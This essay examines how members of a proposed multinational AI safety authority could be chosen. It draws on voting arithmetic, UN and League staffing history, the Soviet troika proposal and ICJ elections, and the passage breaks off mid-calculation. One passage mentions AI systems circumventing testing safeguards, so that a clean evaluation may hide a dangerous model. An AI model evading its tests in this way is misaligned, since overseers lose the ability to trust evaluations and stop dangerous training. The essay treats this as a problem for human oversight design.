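# Choosing the Members of a Multinational AI Safety Authority: Nationality Balance and Technical Merit

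## What the authority would do and how its members could be chosen

In a joint AI project, several governments together fund and oversee the development of frontier AI, the most capable AI models of the day. Developers create such a model in a training run, a computation that can occupy a large data centre for weeks or months. A safety authority is the body inside the project that can stop or delay training or deployment on safety grounds. Its members, each a national of some state, would read test results, question the engineers and vote.

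No such authority exists, but several writers have designed projects that could contain one. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a single secure facility that would have a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI and could stop a training run at signs of dangerous capabilities. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) explores a partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies that would carry out frontier training runs. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat and controlled by a board of state representatives, with no separate safety body. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* includes two independent expert boards but leaves ultimate control with the member countries.

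Governments have begun to move in the same direction. On 2 December 2026, seven European states and the European Commission launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion for its first phase, according to the Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026). It should start work in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the Commission, asked UN members to consider a new international body for frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Neither the United States nor China signed the call. The proposed body would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. It would watch developers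 from outside, whereas a safety authority would sit within the project and could halt the work.

### Nine members and five votes

Suppose an authority has nine members and needs five votes to stop a training run. The data centre is in one country, the host state. The other participants are partner states, several of which distrust one another. Partway through a run, the evaluators report a worrying result, and the members have a few days to decide whether to stop it.

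A stop would hurt some states more than others. The host may lose investment, jobs and a technological lead that its government has promised to voters. A partner that has put in little money would lose little. A partner with its own AI programme might welcome the delay, because it could use the time to catch up. The MAGIC and Forethought plans would require members to give up frontier training outside the project, partly to reduce this motive, but it would return as soon as anyone suspected a partner of cheating.

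The host also controls the site. Its police guard the building and its grid supplies the power, so it could in principle ignore a vote. Hausenloy and colleagues would put the facility in a neutral country and suggest Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing. Forethought accepts that half the computing power will be in the United States. Its plan would give the leaders of all founding members access to kill switches and split the encrypted model among those states so that no single state can steal it. These safeguards help enforce a stop once the members have voted for one, but they don't affect how the members vote.

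Simple arithmetic shows how much a few loyal votes matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the danger is real and that each open-minded member has a 70 percent chance of recognising it, independently of the others. Other members vote to continue whatever the evidence.

| Members who always vote to continue | Votes required from the rest | Chance that the authority stops the run |
|---|---|---|
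| 0 | 5 of 9 | 90% |
| 1 | 5 of 8 | 81% |
| 2 | 5 of 7 | 65% |
| 3 | 5 of 6 | 42% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 | 17% |

A member whose government wants delay makes the opposite error more likely. If the run is safe and each open-minded member wrongly votes to stop it with a probability of 30 percent, nine such members halt it about 10 percent of the time. Replacing one of them with a member who always votes to stop raises the figure to 19 percent. With one loyal member on each side, the authority stops a dangerous run 87 percent of the time and a safe one 13 percent of the time, which is close to the result with nine open-minded members. The strongest argument for balancing nationalities is that opposed loyalties partly cancel. They do so only if the seats go to states whose interests conflict, so choosing members of different nationalities from close allies would not achieve it.

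Technical merit matters because of the 70 percent. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that a model may improve so rapidly during training that a check afterwards comes too late. Members would therefore have to act on partial evidence, which may also be misleading. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the text of the September appeal, refers to recent cases of AI systems circumventing testing safeguards. A clean result may mean that the model is safe or that it circumvented the test, and an alarming one may come from a badly built test. Telling these cases apart requires someone who has run such evaluations.

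Few people have the technical expertise the authority would need, and they work in few places. In 2023 Hausenloy and colleagues described a handful of American companies as leading the field. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) lists concentration of expert talent as a possible criterion for choosing which states should form a core group on advanced AI, and warns that later summit hosts might lack the safety expertise of the early ones. The September appeal asks that countries in every region get access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation, which implies that many now lack it.

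Choosing all nine members on merit alone might therefore produce a body of only two or three nationalities, with many members who were colleagues at the same companies, while choosing for balance alone might produce one whose members cannot follow the evidence. If each member's chance of recognising a real danger fell from 70 to 60 percent, the chance of a stop would drop from 90 to 73 percent, a loss larger than one captive vote would cause but smaller than two would. The true loss could be larger, since members who don't understand the evidence tend to defer to whoever sounds sure, and that may well be the colleague from the host state. The assumption that members judge independently also overstates the merit-only body's chance of a stop, because experts from the same few laboratories will tend to make the same mistakes.

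### How a member comes to act for a state

A national delegate is a member who decides as their home government wishes, with or without an order. A member can become one in four main ways, and a remedy for one may not prevent another.

The crudest way for a government to influence a member is to tell its national how to vote. The usual legal safeguard is to have members serve in a personal capacity, so that they represent no government and may take no instructions. How well this works depends on the other rules. If a government can remove its national, for example, the member may guess how it wants them to vote and comply without being told. *Selection and Appointment in International Adjudication* (Larsson, Squatrito and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 24 permanent international courts and of the research on them, reports that a state can do this at the Economic Court of the Commonwealth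 of Independent States, where it can remove a judge it appointed without the agreement of other states.

A government can influence a member through career incentives without ever contacting them. A judge who wants a second term has reason to please whoever decides on it, and Larsson and colleagues note that this incentive is stronger where the court publishes individual votes. The firmest evidence they cite comes from American state courts, where the wish to keep office changes some judges' decisions in prominent cases. For international courts, they treat the effect as a well-grounded expectation. A single non-renewable term removes the incentive to seek reappointment, but the judge may want another senior national or international post afterwards, and the home government's support often decides who gets one. An AI specialist has a wider choice of employers than a retired international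 judge, which should reduce the government's influence. But some of those employers will be the companies that build the model, so rules on later employment would have to cover them too.

In a selection effect, a government does not need to pressure or reward a member, because it chose someone who already agreed with it. At the European Court of Human Rights, governments that hoped to join the European Union appear to have appointed relatively activist judges to signal commitment, while some governments that disliked the court's activism have begun to appoint more restrained ones. Long terms and guarantees of independence do not counter this effect and may entrench it. Only changing who chooses the members can help, for instance by having a panel screen nominees or by letting other states vote on them.

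Being nominated by a government may also make a member more loyal to it, in addition to any effect of governments choosing sympathetic people. Larsson and colleagues describe an experiment by Puig and Strezhnev on arbitrators, the private judges whom the two sides appoint in disputes between investors and states. The arbitrators tended to favour the side that had appointed them, even apart from this selection effect. If the finding extends to public bodies, a government would gain some favour even from a nominee it did not know.

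An honest member with a secure post, whom the home government did not choose, may still see a question much as compatriots do. Judges often face cases with more than one plausible answer, and their backgrounds can then influence which answer they choose. Waibel and Wu find that arbitrators from developing countries are less likely to hold states liable to foreign investors, and suggest that these arbitrators better understand the conditions in which such states govern. Engineers who trained in one country's laboratories may likewise share a view of how much an ambiguous test result proves. Guarantees of independence do not remove a shared outlook, but a body can mix backgrounds so that five voting members do not all have the same one, or it can exclude certain members from certain decisions.

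These influences are hard to tell apart in practice. Judges on several courts show home-state bias, meaning they are more likely to decide for their own state than other judges in the same case are. But their voting records look much the same whichever influence caused the bias. A designer who does not know the cause has reason to combine remedies.

### The steps of an appointment

Membership rules apply at different stages, starting with eligibility rules, which determine who may stand. Half of the 24 courts surveyed by Larsson and colleagues expressly forbid having two judges from the same state. A safety authority would presumably add a requirement for technical experience and a rule about ties to AI companies.

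The common practice is national nomination, in which governments or national groups propose the candidates. A selection effect is most likely to arise at this stage. At some courts, a panel of experts then assesses the nominees before states elect or appoint them. Governments can also screen candidates for their own purposes. At the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, a committee at first brokered a balance of regions and backgrounds. Later, member states began interviewing candidates themselves, including about their views on specific issues, and candidates travelled to Washington and Brussels to win support.

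The next step is election or appointment. In 12 of the 24 courts, individual states appoint judges directly or all the states must agree on them. In seven courts judges are elected by majority, and in four by a larger majority. Only the Caribbean Court of Justice leaves the choice of its ordinary judges to an independent commission, which includes representatives of bar associations, civil society and universities. Requiring every state's consent appeals to states that distrust one another, but it lets a single state block appointments. Zimbabwe blocked appointments to the Tribunal of the Southern African Development Community until the tribunal could take no new complaints. The United States began to block appointments to the WTO Appellate Body in 2016. By September 2019 only three of its seven seats were filled, and two of those terms were due to end in December, which would leave too few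 members to hear a case.

A safety authority would be more exposed to this tactic than a court, because disputes can wait until a court resumes work, but a training run continues while the authority is unable to act. As long as stopping a run takes five votes, each empty seat has the same effect as a vote to continue, and with five seats empty no run can be stopped. A government that wanted no interruptions could get its way by rejecting every candidate. One remedy is to let members stay in office until their successors arrive. Scholars recommended this for the Southern African tribunal, but its member states did not adopt it.

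Some bodies exclude members from particular decisions. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights bars judges from cases that involve their own state, while roughly half of all international courts include a national of the state under complaint on the panel. Exclusion is simpler for courts in one respect, because a case names its parties, whereas a vote to stop a training run affects every participating state. If the host's national steps aside and stopping a run still requires five votes, the absence has the same effect as a vote to continue, so an exclusion rule has to lower the threshold or supply a substitute.

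The last steps are to set the length of members' terms and the rules for removing them. Terms in the survey average six years, and 16 of the 24 courts allow reappointment. Removal is rare and usually requires misconduct or illness. At most courts the other judges decide, and the European Court of Human Rights requires two-thirds of them to agree. A drawback is that judges may be slow to act against a colleague. At six courts, however, states control removal entirely. In a body that decides within days, a government that could recall its national overnight could change the outcome of a vote already under way.

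### One member per state, or fewer seats than states

All these steps work differently depending on whether every state has a seat. Larsson and colleagues distinguish full representation, where the number of judges equals or is proportional to the number of member states, from selective representation, where the treaty fixes a smaller number. Eight of the 24 courts have full representation, among them the European Court of Human Rights and the Court of Justice of the European Union. The other 16, including every court with global reach, have selective representation.

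With full representation, each state in effect fills its own seat. Other states may have a formal right to object, but they seldom use it because each wants its own nominee to pass. A member then depends mainly on one government. That government's influence shrinks as the body grows, because one judge among 28 counts for much less than one among three, unless several states want the same thing. Under selective representation, a candidate must win support from many states, which favours people whom most of them can accept and gives governments a reason to nominate such people. The disadvantage is that some states have no seat. Some courts reduce this disadvantage by rotating seats, as the Court of the Economic Community of West African States does with seven judgeships among 15 countries.

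The main practical argument for full representation is that a judge from the country concerned knows its law and can read documents that colleagues cannot. This argument is weaker for AI safety, because a test of a model's behaviour means the same thing in every country. The political argument still applies, because states that distrust one another will each want a member of their own. CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that 12 European nations established in 1954 (Hoos and Irgens, *The European Commission is playing with words*), tries to combine expertise with national representation by giving each member state one scientific and one political delegate on its governing council. But that council oversees a laboratory, and its decisions can usually wait for the next meeting.

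How to choose the authority's nine members depends on how many states join. Forethought's plan lists nine founding states, so each could have one national on the body, provided that New Zealand and the Netherlands can each supply an evaluator as good as any from the United States. The plan also invites other countries to join later. Once a tenth state joins, the authority must either add a seat and reconsider its threshold of five, or leave one state with no national on the body and let the others decide on its behalf.

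## The international civil servant and the Soviet troika proposal

A state can accept decisions made by other countries' nationals if it believes those nationals do not work for their own governments. The League of Nations, founded after the First World War, was the first organisation to build a large staff on that belief, though it nearly adopted a different system. *The International Civil Servant in Law and in Fact* (Hammarskjöld, 1961), a lecture given at Oxford by the UN's second Secretary-General, describes an early plan by the British official Maurice Hankey for nine national secretaries, each with a staff from his own country, who would take turns as secretary to the League's Council. International bureaux before the war had worked in a similar way, with officials on loan from governments.

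Eric Drummond, the League's first Secretary-General, hired a single staff from many countries. Arthur Balfour, the British member of the Council, wrote in a report that officials, once appointed, served only the League and no longer their own countries. Drummond had to find the best people available without letting any nation or group of nations monopolize the posts. Staff regulations then forbade officials to seek or receive instructions from any government.

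The promise was easier to keep because these officials decided little. Drummond followed the British civil service, in which ministers make the political choices and permanent officials carry them out. He never addressed the League's Assembly, and his staff were supposed to prepare decisions without suggesting what they should be. The members of a safety authority would make the contested decision themselves, so they could not leave responsibility for it to a minister.

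### Articles 100 and 101

The UN Charter of 1945 turned the League's staff rule into a treaty obligation. Under Article 100, printed in the United Nations' *Chapter XV*, staff may not seek or receive instructions from any government or other outside authority, and member states agree to respect the exclusively international character of the staff's work and not to try to influence them. According to Hammarskjöld, the behaviour of German and Italian fascists in the League years had shown why the rule had to bind governments as well as officials. The Soviet Union was one of the four powers that proposed the article, and the founding conference accepted it unanimously.

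Several other rules support the ban. New staff sign a declaration that repeats its substance. The organisation pays them from its own budget, on a scale tied to the best-paid national civil service, so that they don't need a government's money. Article 105 gives them immunity for official acts. The Secretary-General appoints them under Article 101, and governments have no formal say. During the preparations in London, one delegation proposed that a government have to consent before the UN hired any of its nationals. Most states refused, because this would have let governments indirectly press the Secretary-General.

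Article 101(3) ranks competence above geography. It makes efficiency, competence and integrity the "paramount consideration" in hiring, with "due regard" for recruiting as widely as possible. Hammarskjöld read the second part as a call for staff from many places, not for representatives of political camps. But if two candidates are both good enough and the better one comes from a country that already has many posts, the article can support choosing either. If the article requires choosing the most competent candidate, a safety authority would draw its members narrowly, from wherever AI talent is concentrated. If it requires only a minimum standard, the appointing body could balance nationalities among everyone who passes, and the dispute would shift to how high to set the standard.

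### The Congo and the three officials

The Congo became independent from Belgium in June 1960. Within weeks Belgian troops intervened and the province of Katanga declared its secession. In July the Security Council authorised Secretary-General Hammarskjöld, in a single paragraph, to give the Congolese government military assistance in consultation with that government. The government then split into rival authorities, each backed by some UN members. The Council could not agree on what its mandate now meant, so Hammarskjöld had to interpret it, and almost anything he did would help one side.

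On 23 September 1960 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called on the General Assembly to abolish Hammarskjöld's post. According to the United Nations record of the speech, he wanted three officials in its place, one each from the Western military alliances, the socialist states and the neutralist states. The plan became known as the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses. Later versions gave each of the three a veto.

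Khrushchev's grievance was over the Congo, where he accused Hammarskjöld of siding with the colonial powers against the prime minister, Patrice Lumumba. But his argument applied beyond the Congo. States agree on vague mandates because they cannot agree on precise ones, and whoever fills in the details is making policy. Even a scrupulous official's background will influence those details, and an oath cannot prevent this because the official does not notice it. Replacing the official would not help either. After Lumumba's murder, Khrushchev (1961), in *Instructions of N. S. Khrushchev to the CPSU CC*, told his party's leadership that any single Secretary-General would serve the West under the existing structure. He added that he did not want the socialist camp to dominate the others, only to prevent any group from dominating it. By President Kennedy's account, in the records published with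 the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev told him at their Vienna meeting in June 1961 that there was no such thing as a neutral person. If that is right, fairness has to come from a structure in which each camp has a representative and nothing happens without the consent of all.

Khrushchev was concerned about more than one African war. He expected a disarmament treaty to put international armed forces at the UN's disposal, and he asked who would then control their use. A state that gives up its own means of protection has good reason to ask this. Members of a joint AI project would have the same concern if they had given up their own frontier training.

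Khrushchev's case was weakened by the fact that the Soviet Union already had a veto over the choice of Secretary-General and had let Hammarskjöld's appointment pass. He wanted to require consent to every act, whereas the Charter's drafters had deliberately limited the unanimity requirement to the selection. They had also rejected a three-year term because so short a period might weaken the holder's independence. His division of the world into three camps was also crude. Dozens of states with little in common would have shared the neutralist seat, and one official could not represent all their interests any better than one Secretary-General could represent everyone's.

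The Soviet Union soon applied the idea to a technical body, the organisation that negotiators in Geneva were designing to verify a ban on nuclear tests. In March 1961 it demanded a council of three who would have to act unanimously. Menzies complained to Australians in *Statement by the Prime Minister* that Moscow had accepted a single neutral administrator more than a year earlier. The Soviet delegate, Semyon Tsarapkin, explained that his side was "never again going to be caught with a neutral", TIME reported. In its April 1961 *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*, the State Department judged that the change would in effect nullify independent inspection, since the state under suspicion could block it.

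### Neutral people and neutral acts

Hammarskjöld gave his Oxford lecture in May 1961, while the Soviet Union was demanding his removal, so he was defending himself as well as a doctrine. He conceded much of Khrushchev's premise by accepting that officials have sympathies and ideals like anyone else. But he said the Charter requires them to know their own leanings and keep them out of their official acts, as people expect of judges. At a press conference two weeks later, he summed this up by saying that no man is neutral, but a man of integrity can take neutral action.

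He also separated two meanings of neutrality. A Secretary-General cannot be neutral in the sense of never taking a stand on a controversial matter, because the Charter lets the Council and the Assembly give him political tasks, but he must carry out those tasks free of any national or ideological interest. On this view, a decision that angers a powerful state may be a sign of neutrality. Refusing to act until all states agreed would have spared him criticism, but it would have meant abandoning the Congo operation that the Council and the Assembly had ordered.

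Nobody else can see an official's self-examination. A biased official and an honest one may give the same account of themselves, and the biased one may believe it. But Hammarskjöld did not rely on conscience alone. He first consulted the Charter, the law and earlier resolutions, which reduce the room for personal judgement. He also worked with advisory committees, including one on the Congo, whose member governments held opposed positions. These committees gave him much of what a troika would have offered, since each camp could object early and in private, but no camp could stop him from acting.

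Moscow dropped the troika plan soon after Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash in September 1961. A week after his death, Kennedy said in his *Address to the United Nations* that even a troika's three horses have only one driver. By October Moscow was proposing a single temporary head, according to *Soviet 'Troika' Plan Dropped*, a report in New Zealand's newspaper archive, Papers Past. The dispute then narrowed from who would make decisions to whom the new Secretary-General would have to consult. TIME reported that the Soviets wanted three assistants whom he would have to consult on every issue, while the Americans would accept five without that requirement.

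### A veto over stopping and a veto over continuing

When three officials each hold a veto, disagreement blocks action, which benefits whichever side prefers inaction. In the test-ban talks, that meant no inspection. A training run continues by default, so if all three officials had to agree to stop it, any one bloc could keep it going until it finished. A project could instead require all three to approve each further stage, but then any bloc could halt the work, even one that only wanted delay.

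The earlier invented odds illustrate the size of the difference. The chance of a vote to stop a run is 70 percent if the run is dangerous and 30 percent if it is safe.

| Rule | Dangerous run stopped | Safe run stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 70% | 30% |
| Two of three must vote to stop | 78% | 22% |
| All three must agree to stop | 34% | 3% |
| All three must agree to continue | 97% | 66% |

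These figures assume open-minded members. One of the three can block every stop by always voting to continue if stopping requires unanimity, or keep any run from finishing by always voting to stop if continuing requires it. Majority voting is less affected. With one member who always votes to continue, the majority still stops a dangerous run 49 percent of the time. Khrushchev's remedy is therefore most likely to fail in the situation he described, where every official acts for a camp.

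Hammarskjöld's model is quicker, but it has less to rely on in an emergency. He could draw on the Charter and years of resolutions, whereas a safety authority would have few precedents for an ambiguous test result. Consulting governments takes time and lets them press their nationals while the run continues, so the project would have to do most of that work beforehand by agreeing which results require a stop. It could also borrow a little from the troika by letting any one member pause a run for, say, 48 hours, after which only a majority could extend the pause. This would give a state that feared a hostile majority time to make its case, while limiting how long a state that only wanted delay could hold up the run.

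### How governments got their influence back

States that had in London rejected a right of consent later sought something close to it. In 1952 and 1953 American authorities publicly investigated the loyalty of US citizens on the UN's staff, and some other countries adopted similar measures. The UN could not exclude governments entirely, because it had no investigators of its own and needed their records on applicants. The Secretary-General accepted information from governments but kept the power to decide. He held that dismissing someone on a government's suspicion, without seeing the evidence, would amount to taking instructions. Hammarskjöld said that Washington recognised this principle in the hearing procedures it set up.

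Government clearance of candidates would be harder to resist in an AI project. Members of a safety authority would see details of dangerous capabilities and might have access to the model itself, so states would insist on security vetting. A government that vets its own nationals can reject a candidate it finds inconvenient and claim that the reasons are secret. The UN's answer would work here only if the appointing body had people cleared to read the vetting file.

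Secondment, the loan of an official by a government that expects to take the person back, weakens the doctrine without breaking any rule. In 1945, the commission that prepared the UN's first staff rules warned that officials on loan could not be expected to put international interests fully first, because their future depended on their governments. Hammarskjöld welcomed some seconded officials for technical work but thought the UN's independence would come under serious strain if they made up more than about a third of the staff. The UN has still relied on secondment where expertise was scarce, as in its weapons inspections in Iraq. A new safety authority would be tempted to do the same, because national AI institutes and companies already employ the people it needs and could lend them within weeks. Hammarskjöld's limit of a third applied to a staff of thousands, most of whom never cast a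 vote, whereas three members on loan to a body of nine could decide many close votes.

Money can create the same dependence. Some governments have topped up their nationals' UN salaries, and the Soviet Union made its nationals hand back part of theirs, so the home government controlled how much the official kept. AI companies pay far more than any public salary scale, which would make a government supplement look reasonable and perhaps necessary. The authority would do better to pay high salaries itself.

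Custom has also reserved some posts for particular nationalities, even though the rules leave them open. An American has led the World Bank and a European the International Monetary Fund (IMF) since the 1940s, and from 1997 a succession of French nationals ran UN peacekeeping. The favoured government then has a large part in choosing the person, and candidates are compared on competence only with others from the same country or region. A host state that supplied the first chair of a safety authority could come to treat the post as its own.

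### Whether officials favour their own countries

Wartime departures offer some evidence of officials' loyalties. Kim and Gray (2025), in *The Determinants of 'International Men'*, studied who stayed at the League and at its sister body, the International Labour Organization (ILO), as the Second World War spread. They counted officials as having stayed if they received a 1940 indemnity that both organisations paid only to people still in service. Among 580 League officials, those who had once worked for their home government were 9 percentage points less likely to have stayed, after allowing for nationality, sex, age and type of work. Swiss staff were 26 points more likely to stay at the League, probably because they were already at home. The gap for former government employees was 28 points at the ILO, but that sample had only 58 people, and the ILO's archive had kept biographies only of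 officials considered important. Officials with longer service were more likely to stay at the ILO, but length of service made no clear difference at the League, so the study gives only weak support to the hope that an organisation can teach loyalty. The results are also preliminary, and leaving Geneva in wartime is very different from bending a decision to suit one's government.

World Bank projects provide evidence on everyday decisions. Researchers examined more than 50,000 contract awards in 1,729 projects, comparing those where the Bank's staff worked in their own countries with those where they worked abroad. Local firms won more often when staff worked at home. Yet procedures that shut out competition, a common warning sign of corruption, seemed to be less frequent in those projects, and the researchers concluded that the staff were using local knowledge well. From the difference in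 awards alone, the researchers could not have distinguished favouritism from expertise. The same problem would arise with a host-state engineer who votes to continue a run because she knows the laboratory well.

In 25 UN agencies between 1996 and 2022, when a country's national was head or deputy head, the number of professional staff from that country grew about 4 percent a year faster than it otherwise would have. There was no such effect for locally hired support staff. Part of the effect seems to come from home governments increasing their voluntary contributions when one of their nationals is in charge. A safety authority's members might therefore vote impartially but still depend on evaluators whom a chair had recruited from one country.

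Some of the strongest support for Khrushchev's premise that officials bring a point of view to technical work concerns ideology rather than nationality. Lang (2024), in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations*, assembled the biographies of 835 IMF mission chiefs, the officials who lead the design of the Fund's policy advice to a country, for the years 1980 to 2016. Their ideological leanings influenced the policies they recommended, according to Bocconi University's account of the research. Giving each bloc a seat would balance such leanings only if they matched nationality. In AI safety they may not, since two engineers from rival countries could satisfy any rule on nationality and still vote the same way because both think the danger is exaggerated.

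## National nomination and election at the International Court of Justice

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court in The Hague, decides disputes between states and gives legal opinions to UN bodies. It has elements of both Hammarskjöld's model and Khrushchev's. Its 15 judges serve in a personal capacity, but governments elect them and by custom share out the seats among groups of states. The election rules have changed little since 1946.

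### From nomination to majority

The *1945 Statute of the International Court of Justice* (Centre for International Law, 1945) sets out the procedure. Under Article 2, judges must be independent people of high moral character, "elected regardless of their nationality", who could hold the highest judicial office in their own countries or are recognised experts in international law. Under Article 3, no two judges may be nationals of the same state. Article 9 asks voters to ensure that the Court as a whole represents the main forms of civilisation and the principal legal systems. Nationality therefore does not affect whether a candidate qualifies, but it can affect whether voters should choose them. The UN's rule on hiring staff contains a similar tension between merit and nationality.

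A dual national counts as a national of the state where they ordinarily exercise their civil and political rights. A safety authority would need a similar rule, because AI researchers often move between countries and some hold two passports. Without such a rule, a state could gain a second seat through a candidate who stood as a national of another country.

National groups in the Permanent Court of Arbitration, rather than governments, formally nominate the candidates. The Permanent Court, an older body in The Hague, keeps a list of people willing to serve as arbitrators. Each member state names up to four legal experts to this list, and they form its national group. A group can nominate up to four candidates, including at most two of its own nationals. The ICJ Statute recommends that the group first consult its country's highest court, law faculties and academies.

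The 193-member UN General Assembly and the 15-member Security Council then vote separately but at the same time, by secret ballot. A candidate needs an absolute majority in both, which means 97 votes in the Assembly and eight in the Council. Because the majority is based on all members, abstentions do not lower the number of votes needed. The Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) have no veto in these elections, although they can veto most of the Council's important decisions.

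A third of the Court's seats come up for election every three years, so a regular election fills five. Each organ must keep voting until exactly five candidates have a majority (Center on International Cooperation, *Electing ICJ Judges*, 2026). If six get a majority, that organ votes again on all the candidates. The two organs then compare their lists, and anyone on both is elected. They hold another meeting to fill any remaining seats. In 1960 the Assembly debated whether to restrict later ballots to the leading candidates and decided not to, according to a United Nations memorandum on the procedure (2025). A weak candidate therefore stays on the ballot until they withdraw, so even a losing government has something to bargain with.

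If seats remain empty after three meetings, the General Assembly or the Security Council can ask for a joint conference of six people, three from each. The conference proposes one name for each empty seat, which both organs must accept. If that fails too, the judges already elected fill the seats from among the candidates who received votes in either organ, though no ICJ election has gone that far.

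A joint AI project could copy the double majority. The states that supply most of the computing power could vote in one chamber and all participants in the other, so that neither the large contributors nor the small ones could choose the members alone. This would make deadlock more likely. Delays are tolerable at the ICJ because outgoing judges stay until their successors arrive, and a safety authority would need that protection even more.

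### Why a candidate needs a government

Independent lawyers in national groups, rather than governments, were meant to choose the nominees, but in practice the groups and governments work closely together. In the UK government's *UK candidate for the International Court of Justice election 2026* (2026), ministers said they were "delighted to confirm" the national group's choice, Dapo Akande, an Oxford professor with British and Nigerian nationality. The government published a campaign brochure for him and later advertised his 43 nominations from around the world.

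The size of the electorate explains much of this. A candidate has to win over the foreign ministries of more than half the world's states. A professor or judge can hardly do that alone, but a government can do it through its embassies and its mission in New York. The voting governments also gain little by supporting someone whose own government won't owe them a favor, and they may offend that government if it opposes the candidate. A foreign group may nominate a person whom the home state has passed over, but such a candidate rarely wins.

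Home support is not enough either. In November 2025, the UN held a by-election to replace a Somali judge who had resigned. Ghana's Paul Kuruk, nominated only by his own country's group, withdrew after receiving one vote in the Council's first round, according to the UN record of the meeting. Phoebe Okowa of Kenya, who won, had nominations from eight countries, including Colombia, Sweden and Vanuatu.

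Governments therefore strongly influence which candidates are considered from the start. If a government dislikes a lawyer's views, it can decline to campaign for that lawyer, whom the other 192 states may then never consider. In an AI project, a government could quietly pass over a researcher who had criticised safety at its national laboratory. Letting foreign groups nominate that researcher would help only if candidates could reach the voters without a government's campaign, for instance through public hearings that the project paid for.

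### Seats held by custom

The Statute does not reserve seats for particular regions, but for decades the Court's regional balance matched the Security Council's. Judges from the permanent members counted towards their regions' shares, so the American, British and French judges held three of the five seats that went to the Western European and Others Group, which also includes Australia and Canada.

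| Regional group | Judges before February 2018 | Judges from February 2018 | Judges from February 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Asia-Pacific | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Africa | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Eastern Europe | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The permanent members have maintained this custom partly through their votes in the Council. If all five support one another's candidates, each candidate needs only three more votes there. In the Assembly they have just five of the 97 votes required, so the custom also depends on the support of many other states.

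China had no judge from 1967 to 1985, but it put forward no candidate in that period. Britain, by contrast, lost its seat in the 2017 election. After Lebanon's Nawaf Salam won a seat, India's Dalveer Bhandari, who was seeking re-election, and Britain's Christopher Greenwood competed for the last one. The Council preferred Greenwood, but the Assembly preferred Bhandari. Greenwood withdrew after 11 days, leaving the Court without a British judge for the first time. Freedman argued in *Politics won out over international law in recent UN election* that politics had decided the contest rather than the candidates' suitability. Britain had no veto, so it could prolong the deadlock but could not make the Assembly accept its candidate.

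Russia lost its seat in November 2023, when Kirill Gevorgian, a judge since 2015 and the Court's vice-president, was not re-elected. UN News (2023) reported that the Assembly settled on five other candidates in its first round, while the Council needed five rounds. According to Meduza's *Russia loses International Court of Justice seat for the first time* (2023), the Court had always had a Russian or Soviet judge since it began work in 1946. Romania's Bogdan Aurescu was among the winners, so Eastern Europe kept both its seats and the regional balance did not change.

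They could do so because the privilege was only a custom. If the Statute had guaranteed each permanent member a judge, Russia could have blocked the change, because amending the Statute requires the approval of all five. The host state of a joint AI project will probably want a seat on the safety authority and may ask for it in the treaty. If the host held its seat only by custom, the partners could refuse it one after it had abused its position. They would also have to consider whether a host without a member would still obey a vote to stop, just as states have sometimes had to decide whether to accept a court on which they have no judge.

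### The election of 3 November 2026

Nine candidates stood for five seats in November 2026, and each state could vote for up to five of them in the first round. Judges from France, India, Jordan, Kenya and Brazil held the seats, and only the Jordanian and Kenyan judges sought re-election. EJIL:Talk!'s *The 2026 ICJ Election* (2026) pointed out that if France kept its seat, another region would have to lose one for Britain's Akande to win.

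| Candidate | Assembly (97 needed) | Council (8 needed) |
|---|---|---|
| Rena Lee, Singapore | 151 | 13 |
| François Alabrune, France | 146 | 13 |
| Dapo Akande, United Kingdom | 129 | 11 |
| Phoebe Okowa, Kenya | 117 | 6 |
| Mahmoud Hmoud, Jordan | 106 | 10 |
| Jin-Hyun Paik, South Korea | 92 | 7 |
| Charles Chernor Jalloh, Sierra Leone | 82 | 5 |
| Marcelo Vázquez-Bermúdez, Ecuador | 73 | 9 |
| Luz del Carmen Ibáñez Carranza, Peru | 5 | 0 |

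Each organ had given exactly five candidates a majority. Lee, Alabrune, Akande and Hmoud had majorities in both and were elected at once. The Assembly's fifth choice was Okowa, and the Council's was Vázquez-Bermúdez.

With one seat left, each state had a single vote, and support for Okowa and Vázquez-Bermúdez fell sharply. Okowa dropped from 117 to 89 votes in the Assembly, and Vázquez-Bermúdez from nine to three in the Council. Many states had been willing to include them among five names but did not make them their first choice. Okowa and Jalloh, the two African candidates, together took ten Council votes. EJIL:Talk! concluded that Vázquez-Bermúdez, of Ecuador, had led in the Council earlier more because votes were split between the African candidates than because states wanted a Latin American judge.

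Okowa received only four of those ten Council votes, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), so Jalloh had six. But she led him 89 to 30 in the Assembly. Sierra Leone withdrew Jalloh and backed Okowa, and its envoy told the Assembly that "saving Africa's seat matters more than any one national candidate". Ecuador and South Korea also withdrew their candidates. In the third round, Okowa beat Peru's Ibáñez Carranza 13 to 0 in the Council and also won the Assembly.

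Britain thus regained a judge, and Latin America went from two to one. Latin America lost the seat through separate choices about individual candidates, without any organ voting to take it away, and because African states had reached an agreement that Latin American states did not match. Peru kept its candidate in the race to the end, although she had received five Assembly votes in the first round. A safety authority that relied on custom for its regional balance could also lose it through a series of votes that each seemed reasonable.

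### What a secret ballot reveals

The UN publishes how many votes each candidate received but not who cast them. The totals can still show a minimum number of states that must have supported two candidates at once. In the Council, Lee received 13 votes and Hmoud ten, which makes 23 votes from only 15 members. If no member had supported both, there would have been at most 15. The eight extra votes must have come from members who voted for both:

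13 + 10 − 15 = 8

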